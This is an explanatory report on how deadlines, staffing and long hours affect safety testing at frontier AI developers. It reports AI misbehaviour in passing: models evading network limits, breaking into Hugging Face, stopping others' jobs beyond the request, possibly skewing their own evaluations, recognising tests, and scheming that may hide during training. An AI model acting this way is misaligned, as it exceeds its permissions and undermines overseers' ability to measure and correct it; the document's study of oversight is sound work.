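# Work pace, working hours and staffing in safety research at frontier AI developers

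## What safety staff do and what sets their deadlines

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their safety staff are the researchers and engineers who study, test for and reduce dangerous behaviour or misuse of models. These teams are small, and other parts of the company set many of their deadlines. Product teams choose launch dates, and large training runs start when enough computers are available.

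It is hard for outsiders to tell whether short deadlines, long hours and thin staffing make safety work worse. Unnamed employees have told reporters about rushed tests, and the companies publish their own accounts. Researchers have carefully measured how tiredness or understaffing affects people's work, but mostly in other occupations. The fullest source on the safety work itself is the system card, a long document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Because the company is describing its own conduct, its admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances.

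### The kinds of safety work

Alignment research is the study of how to make a model pursue the goals its developer intended and stay within the limits people set for it. Much of this research takes a long time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) credits the improved behaviour of the GPT-6 Astra model to several long-running projects. They range from changes in pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, to more careful grading in reinforcement learning, when it learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Launch dates do not govern such research, but the training schedule has some effect on it, because a method that is not ready when a training run starts may have to wait for a later model.

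Before a company releases a model, safety staff test what it can do and how it behaves. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into well-defended computers. Staff compare the results with the levels in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level. Other tests check for deception or actions nobody asked for. In red-teaming, testers attack the model's safeguards.

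Much of the testing is automated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions in which one AI model probes another and a third scores the result. Experts also inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, and the full alignment assessment took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". The launch date sets the deadline for this work, because managers need the results to decide on release and the company publishes a system card with each major model.

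Safeguards are the defences released with a model. Staff train the model to refuse certain requests, build classifiers (programs that screen requests, answers or actions) and restrict what high-risk accounts can do. These safeguards have to work on launch day, so they have the same deadline as testing. Building them also leaves less time for testing, because staff can't test a safeguard until it is built.

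Monitoring begins inside the company, continues after release and has no end date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system for internal work with Astra that pages people who can stop a task in progress. A launch adds traffic to watch. Keeping one person on call at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is just over four 40-hour workweeks.

Incidents create work that nobody can schedule in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it repaired its isolation, network controls and monitoring. Unless a developer keeps people in reserve for such work, the hours come out of research or testing.

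### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example to follow because Anthropic described the steps that led to it as well as the test results. Safety staff were already at work during training, when the company saved copies of the model and tested them. An automated tool summarised several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behaviour in training, and researchers reviewed the summaries at many points. They found, among other things, that the model sometimes got round network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut a task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes.

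A developer's employees use a new model well before customers do. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as tests from training suggested a snapshot was ready. It added a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview after seeing early signs of unusual capability. During the review, only a small group could use the model, while staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

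The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only during the following weeks of internal use. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job, whoever was running it. Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this behaviour. Its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and rare behaviour takes many transcripts to spot. A small test group cannot reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and the 24-hour limit led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. Only the last reason is purely about time, so a longer review of the same design might also have missed the behaviour. Anthropic intends to keep the review and rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot of the model, so that some of the work happens sooner.

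More than five weeks passed between the start of internal use and the release. Staff found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the training several times in response. Each change produces a new snapshot, and earlier test results may not apply to it. Anthropic reports scores for the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. This is one reason testing bunches up before a launch even at a company that starts early.

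Before release, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to several external evaluators, including government organisations, for tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It then offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Outside groups have tested early copies of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside testers of o3 received both early snapshots and the final launch candidates. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post by OpenAI, describes a review lasting several weeks in which outsiders checked the company's methods rather than repeating its experiments, because few of them had the equipment to do so. According to the same post, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements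 and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, both of which bear on their independence.

An outside tester's workload depends most on the testing window, the time between first access to a near-final model and its release date. Some testers complain in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that their windows have shrunk from weeks to days.

GPT-6 Astra went through similar checks before a much wider release. After the Hugging Face break-in, and with signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework, the company added an initial period of restricted employee access and alignment tests that could block internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening safeguards "across all stages of the training process". Fortune quoted an OpenAI spokesperson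 as saying the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks". So a developer can delay a launch for safety work, at least after a public incident. Testing continued after Astra's release on 3 September, and on 22 September OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because the original runs had been misconfigured.

Outside evaluators have since gained access that does not depend on a launch. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according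 to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant.

### People, hours and weeks

A simple sum describes the workload before a deadline:

**hours available = people × weekly hours × weeks**

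In an invented example, 20 people each work 50 hours a week for four weeks, 4,000 hours in total, but their planned tests need 6,000. Adding staff, working longer hours, extending the deadline or cutting tests would each be enough to close the gap.

| Change | People | Weekly hours | Weeks | Hours available | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 4 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Ten more people | 30 | 50 | 4 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
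| Longer working weeks | 20 | 75 | 4 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| A longer testing window | 20 | 50 | 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| A third fewer tests | 20 | 50 | 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

A manager can also combine these remedies. For example, 24 people working 50 hours a week for five weeks provide the same 6,000 hours. Each remedy has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out.

Extra staff help only if they have access to the model. Outside testers often share a single access point with a usage cap, Axios reported, and adding people means they reach the cap sooner. Newcomers also have to learn the tools, mostly from colleagues who are already short of time. A developer that is unsure what a new model might do has good reason to limit access to a small group, as Anthropic did for its 24-hour review.

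A 75-hour week is longer even than the 72-hour "996" schedule, which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Working 996 would leave this team 240 hours short. The calculation also assumes that people work as well in the seventy-fifth hour of the week as in the first, which is doubtful for a job like reading transcripts for rare signs of deception.

With a six-week window, the company loses two weeks of sales and perhaps some of its lead over rivals. Employees may keep using the model during that time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". If he is right, extra weeks just before a launch come too late to prevent some of the harm, and it is better to start testing during training. Starting early also lets a small team do more work before launch. At an assumed 40 hours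 a week, Apollo's six people at OpenAI will work a little over 4,000 hours in four months, about as many as the twenty people in the illustration.

If a third of the tests are cut, the effect depends on which third. Long tests, in which a model works through many steps with real tools, are slow to build and run, so cutting them is an obvious way to save time. Anthropic's one-day review also fell short on tests of this kind. OpenAI reports in the system card that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that had limited time with Astra, could not complete its long tests of how well people can monitor the model.

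The 6,000 is not fixed either, because one test can lead to more work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so staff built a second set from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. While working on that set, the model discovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers.

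### Limits on hours, staffing and pace

Proposals to ease this pressure change different parts of the calculation, and a company can adopt one without the others. An hours cap limits how many hours a person may work in a given period. If the team in the illustration adopted a cap of 40 hours a week and changed nothing else, its members would be better rested, but its supply would drop to 3,200 hours and the gap would grow from 2,000 to 2,800.

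A minimum staffing rule allows work to proceed only if a set number or share of qualified people are assigned to it. Such a rule could bring the team up to 30, but a manager could then add more tests and still ask all 30 to work 75-hour weeks.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models, without necessarily stopping it, while a pause is a temporary stop to some training, testing or deployment. Either can give safety staff more weeks for each model, but does not determine how many people work in those weeks or how many hours they work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks while staff rebuilt the isolation and monitoring around them. Those staff may well have been in a sprint, a period of unusually long hours before a deadline, but OpenAI's account of the pause does not include their working hours.

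## How release dates shorten safety testing

Testing the finished model is one of the last jobs before a launch, so delays in earlier work shorten it. Suppose a company plans 20 weeks of training and four weeks of testing, and sets the release date to match. If training takes 10% longer, it ends two weeks late, and testers lose half their time unless the company moves the release date. If they then find a serious problem, staff have to use some of the remaining two weeks to retrain the model and test the new version.

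Managers have a reason not to postpone a release for more testing. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo Research, places tests of the final model on the "critical path", the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. Each extra day of these tests delays the release by a day. The company can estimate the sales it would lose from a day's delay, but it can't know beforehand what another day of testing would find.

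### From GPT-4 to o3

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to Windows Central's summary, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person familiar with the tests said they revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A one-week test would have ended long before then, although testers with a tighter deadline might have found those capabilities sooner.

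In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for safety in about a week. Three unnamed people said that safety staff felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that they took a single week and called the timing "squeezed".

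People on both sides of the dispute gave the same figure for the length of the window, so it is well supported. They disagreed about whether it was long enough. The representative thought the team had completed the tests properly, while one of the critics said, "We basically failed at the process." Even the critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected to how OpenAI treated its own procedure.

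The representative also described the team's preparations. In April he and senior leaders agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the fixed launch date would leave it little time for its review.

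OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them and would allow more time in future. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI before the GPT-4o tests, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

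Testing windows remained short in 2025. METR, which tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, received an earlier checkpoint, or snapshot, of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release that February. In April, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. The eight included people involved in testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester called the haste "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

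Some complaints were about the kind of testing as well as its length. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further for misuse, such as making biological weapons. These checks require custom data, extra training and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the claim that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's system card for o3 does report tests of versions with custom training, but its example is a version that does not refuse requests, and removing a model's refusals is a weaker test than training it further in biology.

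OpenAI defended its approach by saying that automation had made testing faster and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released. It also pointed out that no common standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Testing time probably fell by less than the drop from six months to a few days suggests. The GPT-4 figure covers the whole testing period, while the o3 figure covers only how long some testers had access. OpenAI says outside testers of o3 also had early snapshots. The eight people did describe a marked reduction, but the ratio of the two figures does not measure its size.

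METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. It expected the model to score higher with more effort. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's* reproduces these remarks from a TechCrunch article. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes TechCrunch's later clarification that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. METR's statement is therefore good evidence that o3 could score higher than METR measured, but not evidence that METR's testing time had become shorter.

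### Testing windows in 2026

Testers complained to Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks for testing. The article does not name them, give their number or identify the models they worked on. It is more specific about the other pressures on them.

A usage cap on shared access can make even a reasonable testing window too short. If five groups equally share a connection that allows 500 test runs a day, each gets 100, and a group that needs 3,000 runs will take a month however many staff it has.

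Better tests are also getting more expensive. Models score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked him for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the testing itself.

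Outside evaluators have little leverage to negotiate better terms because developers give them access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, who attributes the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results. That reduces one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that demands another month of testing may still worry about being excluded next time. When o3 was tested, no US law set a minimum testing period that evaluators could have invoked.

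The clearest admission by a developer is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Staff "under time pressure" used the model itself to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to interfere with how its own capabilities are measured. It also warns that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

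Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model and partly because it believed its current training methods were generally unlikely to produce them. The first reason is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from tests that the model had helped to debug. The admission is more persuasive, because Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to make it.

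Outside testers had little time with the same model. UK AISI tested an early snapshot for three working days, looking mainly for attempts by the model to sabotage safety research. It found none, but cautioned that the model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or only when confident of escaping notice. Apollo Research received snapshots on 24 and 26 January. Anthropic corrected the published system card on 6 February, 13 days after Apollo's first access.

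Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo. Apollo saw no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo thought new experiments would take significant time to develop, and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic releases models a month or two apart and argues that a few days of outside testing is too little. At that pace, Anthropic would release at least three models during a six-month test like GPT-4's. Developers sometimes take longer, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Both companies took the extra time after seeing signs of unusual capability, but a short testing period is most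 dangerous when no such signs have appeared yet.

### The chance of missing rare behaviour

Some of the cost of lost time can be calculated. Let *p* be the chance that a model shows a certain behaviour in one test run. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it stays hidden through *n* runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing it at least once is what remains:

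**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The formula assumes that the result of one run does not affect the chances in another, and that somebody recognises the behaviour when it occurs. The table shows the results for a tester who can make 100 runs a day.

| Days of testing | Runs | Behaviour in 1 of 1,000 runs | Behaviour in 1 of 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 300 | 26% | 14% |
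| 7 | 700 | 50% | 30% |
| 14 | 1,400 | 75% | 50% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

With three days, the tester will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, but with thirty days will probably catch it. The rate in the last column is roughly the rate at which Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions during training.

Rare behaviour matters because customers use a model far more than testers do. If they run it a million times a day, something that happens once in 1,000 runs will happen about 1,000 times a day. A clean result from a short test does little to rule out such behaviour. After 300 independent runs without an incident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 100.

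Real test runs are rarely independent. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used about 2,400 investigations. If all were independent, the audit would have a 91% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in one in 1,000 runs. But it repeated each of about 770 starting instructions three times. If the repeats always produced the same result, the audit would be equivalent to only about 770 independent runs, and the chance would be 54%. The true figure is probably between the two.

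A skilled tester can do better than the table suggests by choosing situations that provoke the behaviour. If a well-designed scenario brings it out once in 50 runs instead of once in 1,000, 300 runs will almost certainly reveal it. But people need time to study the model, form a suspicion and build a test around it, and Apollo did not have that time with Opus 4.6.

More runs do not help if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Thirty days of the same test would produce many results showing good behaviour but very little information about how the model behaves elsewhere. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified a single test conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

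### Can automation make up for lost time?

This calculation supports OpenAI's reply that automated tests allow shorter testing windows. The chance of detection depends on the number of runs, so a company that does 1,000 runs a day instead of 100 reaches 95% in three days. Developers have the computers to run many tests at once.

Automation can also help choose what to test. In two open-ended audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had 20 AI agents investigate the model in parallel, collected their findings, asked a model for 20 new lines of investigation and had the agents pursue those. Each audit ran about 50 rounds, or roughly 1,000 investigations. One found that the model, which reliably refused direct requests for recipes for controlled substances, sometimes complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an exam question.

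Some testing remains slow even with automation. In uplift trials, researchers measure whether people with a model's help do better at a dangerous task than people without it, and the participants need time to do the task. Experts have to read the strangest transcripts themselves. Automation also does little to speed up the work of outside testers whose use of the model is capped.

Existing tests also become too easy as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said its current hacking tests could no longer track further progress. Running such a test in an hour doesn't help if the results can't distinguish the new model from the last one. Anthropic's account of staff using Opus 4.6 to repair its tests also shows that automated testing needs maintenance, and that this work comes when staff are busiest.

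Automation works well for tests that already exist and still give useful results. It works much less well for models that can do something new, where a missed result matters most.

### Can testing start on an earlier version?

Developers can also save time by testing checkpoints before training ends. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout o3's training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final set on the launch candidates. A former technical employee, quoted by the Financial Times, called it bad practice to test a version other than the one released. OpenAI replied that the versions were almost the same.

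How closely a tested snapshot matches the released model depends on what changes after the test. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on biological and chemical tests, and others on hacking or working autonomously. To be cautious, it used the best score from any snapshot when judging dangerous capabilities. This is sensible for capabilities, since a skill seen in one snapshot may remain in the released model. It works less well for behaviour such as deception, which late training might add or conceal.

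Testers who start on an early snapshot of a model can check later whether their results hold for the final version. UK AISI did most of its work on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to apply to the final model. In this case, starting early recovered testing time. A short final round of tests may be enough if the last changes to the model are small and the tests cover the behaviour those changes could affect.

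Sharing an earlier checkpoint gives testers more time only if they receive it well before the release. METR received an older version of GPT-4.5 only a week before the release, so it had to test an unfinished model without gaining extra time.

### Testing during training

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn argues that a misaligned model may do harm before it is released. Even a perfect test just before release would come too late to prevent that. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in the post that Axios quoted.

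The argument depends on how developers use their models before releasing them to customers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, including Hobbhahn, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that, during this internal use, thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest.

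This was mostly a prediction when both texts appeared in early 2025. There is now at least one serious example. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

The Apollo post proposes that outside evaluators assess the training run itself. They could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and the model's graded attempts at tasks, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Because this work would run alongside training, it should not delay the launch, and the evaluators would have weeks or months to learn how the model behaves.

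Early testing might reveal things that a long test of the final model would miss. According to the post, a model that learns to deceive its trainers will probably need to reason about the deception in writing at first. With practice it may stop writing that reasoning down, and further training may hide the remaining signs. The post estimates, with great uncertainty, a more than about 50% chance that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in training but much harder to detect at the end. Researchers have not yet caught a competent schemer arising in ordinary training, so nobody can check this estimate against a real case.

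There are also practical obstacles. Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an evaluator who has learned a method can't unlearn it. The post suggests starting with old training runs or small samples of data, and keeping the analysis on the developer's own computers. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption, but also a reason to think hard about how they would work.

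Starting tests earlier would not remove all the time pressure. Developers' own alignment work during training already strikes the author as "very rushed and resource-constrained". If an assessor finds a problem halfway through, somebody still has to decide whether to interrupt an expensive training run. Some tests, including those of the finished safeguards, have to wait until the end. METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent customers from causing harm.

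## Working hours and fatigue at AI developers

A team that can't get more time for testing can work longer hours instead. Frontier AI developers do not publish their employees' working hours, so outsiders rely on journalists' interviews and one leaked memo. These describe very long weeks for some technical staff but contain little about safety staff, who may work more or less than their colleagues.

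### Reported hours

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. TechSpot's summary of the interviews, *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), reports that one interviewee, who had a technical job at OpenAI until 2025, worked at least 70 hours in most weeks. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Meta employees described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they were not working.

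The 70-hour figure is one person's recollection, and the 90-hour figure applies only to sprints. TechSpot does not identify any of the interviewees as safety staff and names only one, Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026 and said that engineers there often had to work through the night to fix internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Google and Meta declined to comment. Safety staff probably take part in some of the sprints, since they work towards the same launches as everyone else, but nobody in the summary says so.

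In October 2025, The Wall Street Journal had reported higher figures, with top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. The article, reprinted by Mint as *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025), opens by describing "a group of core artificial-intelligence researchers and executives". The business site PYMNTS overstated this finding by titling its summary *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, although the Journal had written about a small elite. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) is more careful, and says such hours appear limited to highly sought-after experts, some of whom earn seven figures.

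Two of the researchers gave their names. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said that "everyone is working all the time", with no natural stopping point. Josh Batson of Anthropic said the field was trying to fit 20 years of scientific progress into two. PYMNTS calls Batson only a research scientist, but he works on interpretability, so he is the closest to safety staff of anyone named in these reports. Neither researcher is quoted on how many hours they work.

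In a leaked memo from February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin advised employees working on Gemini, the company's family of AI models, to come to the office at least every weekday, and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, notes that The New York Times, which obtained the memo, did not take it as a change in Google's official policy. Brin based the figure on his own experience and offered no data. He wrote that some employees worked less than 60 hours, and criticised a small number who did "the bare minimum".

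Brin wanted his staff to work harder, but he also wrote that people who put in a lot more than 60 hours a week "can burn out or lose creativity", according to AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025). His ideal of 60 hours was 20 to 40 hours shorter than the weeks in the Journal's report.

All these figures come from memory, and people tend to overstate very long weeks. *The Overestimated Workweek?* (1994), by John Robinson and Ann Bostrom, compared Americans' estimates of their working hours with diaries of how they spent their day, and found that those who claimed the longest weeks overestimated the most. Journalists are also more likely to hear from people who find their hours remarkable. The reports are good evidence that some technical staff work far more than a normal week, but they can't show the average at any company.

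Spending data provide a little indirect evidence of weekend work. Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, recorded a jump in weekend takeaway orders in San Francisco in 2025, which Axios cites as a sign that more people were going to work on Saturdays. The orders came from companies of every kind, and people who worked on Saturday may have taken a weekday off. AI startups seem to have helped set the trend. Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at such firms.

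The table below spreads different working weeks evenly over seven days, to show how much time each leaves for rest.

| Hours worked per week | Work per day | Time left per day | Left after eight hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.7 hours | 18.3 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 60 | 8.6 hours | 15.4 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 72 | 10.3 hours | 13.7 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 90 | 12.9 hours | 11.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
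| 100 | 14.3 hours | 9.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

Somebody who works 60 hours a week can still sleep normally and have free time in the evening. At 100 hours, normal sleep leaves less than two hours a day for meals, travel, washing and family. Few people could keep that up for long without losing sleep, and somebody with a commute and a child would also lose sleep at 90 hours.

### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

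The clearest report of strain among safety testers is about UK AISI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as a government organisation set up in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. AISI does not release models, but it tests companies' models before they come out and has to fit its work around their release dates.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the organisation's employees had taken sick leave because of stress. Babel, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the article, adds that these employees were receiving psychological help. Another four people told the Financial Times that tight deadlines for testing models were affecting staff. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, also relayed the finding that tight schedules and worry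 about the technology had lowered morale and led to burnout.

Neither summary gives the hours anyone at UK AISI worked. People can become ill from stress while working ordinary hours, so exhaustion alone does not show that someone was working 90-hour weeks. Long hours, tight schedules and fear of the technology can each cause strain, and they call for different remedies.

Long hours wear people down by leaving too little time to recover. A cap on hours would help, provided the employer also reduced the workload or hired more people.

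A tight schedule can be stressful even in a 40-hour week. UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and could not finish its long monitoring tests of GPT-6 Astra. A tester in that position may work normal hours and still know that the model will be released with important questions unanswered. Shorter hours would make this worse. More days with the model would relieve the pressure, but the developer decides how many UK AISI gets.

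Fear of the technology does not depend on working hours. A former UK AISI employee told the Financial Times that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in what models can do. According to Babel, one reason was that models could help create viruses with no natural equivalent. A specialist who finds such an ability in a model may well keep worrying after work, however short the day was. Time off might help that person recover, but the model would still have the ability when they came back.

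These causes also reinforce each other. Someone who fears a catastrophe may feel unable to stop working, and a manager with the same fear may ask too much of everyone else. Consistent with this, Kommersant also quotes a former employee as saying that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. In such a workplace, people might exceed an hours cap without anyone telling them to.

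The Financial Times also reported similar complaints from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where some senior researchers have resigned. Those employees spoke publicly, while most of the sources on UK AISI were unnamed. The account of UK AISI is still fairly credible, since four people separately pointed to testing deadlines. Its main weakness is the vague count of "several" employees on leave. Most large employers have some staff on stress leave in any year, and without UK AISI's usual rate nobody can tell how much of this leave is due to the nature of the work.

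Even a few absences can matter, however. If a team of eight has three days to test a model and two members are ill, it loses a quarter of its working time. It may also lose the only person who knows how to run a particular test, and three days is too short to train a replacement.

### Output and attention after long hours

During the First World War, British investigators recorded the hours and output of munitions workers, most of them women. John Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the best-known study of output in very long weeks, analyses these records. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that it rose more and more slowly, and output at 70 hours differed little from output at 56. Workers who did not have Sundays off also produced less than their hours would suggest.

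In the earlier example, the team of 20 closed its gap of 2,000 hours on paper by working 75 hours a week instead of 50. More realistically, if output stops growing at 56 hours a week, the longer weeks add the equivalent of at most 480 hours. About three-quarters of the gap would remain, although each person would have given up 25 more hours a week.

The munitions records have an advantage over most modern data because hours depended largely on how urgently the army needed shells, so Pencavel was not simply comparing keen workers with reluctant ones. Such comparisons are a serious problem in studies of researchers, because the people who work longest are often those who most enjoy the job or are best at it.

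The work was very different from safety research, though. A woman shaping fuse parts at a machine did the same physical task all day, and an investigator could count what she made. A safety researcher may spend an hour waiting for results and the next thinking of a better experiment. Interest in the problem may keep researchers going longer than factory workers, or difficult thinking may tire them sooner. Pencavel's study is a good reason to doubt that the seventieth hour is worth as much as the fortieth, but it can't show when a researcher's extra hours stop being useful.

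Laboratory sleep studies measure something closer to the attention that testing requires. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues allowed groups of healthy adults eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, kept another group awake for three days, and repeatedly tested everyone's attention and memory. People allowed six hours or less got steadily worse, until some of their results were as poor as after one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose much less, so they were poor judges of how impaired they had become.

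That last result gives some reason to doubt that researchers can decide for themselves when to stop, because someone two weeks into a sprint may feel fine and still be missing things.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Julian Lim and David Dinges found that short-term sleep deprivation harmed simple sustained attention far more than accuracy on reasoning tasks. A tired researcher might therefore still follow a complicated argument about deceptive models but overlook one strange line in the two-hundredth transcript of the day. Volunteers in the experiments it covered mostly watched for signals on a screen, which is duller than reading transcripts, so the loss of attention in real testing may be smaller.

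The formula for the chance of detecting rare behaviour can include this kind of mistake. It assumed that someone always recognises the behaviour when it appears. If a reader recognises it only a fraction *q* of the time, the formula becomes:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ**

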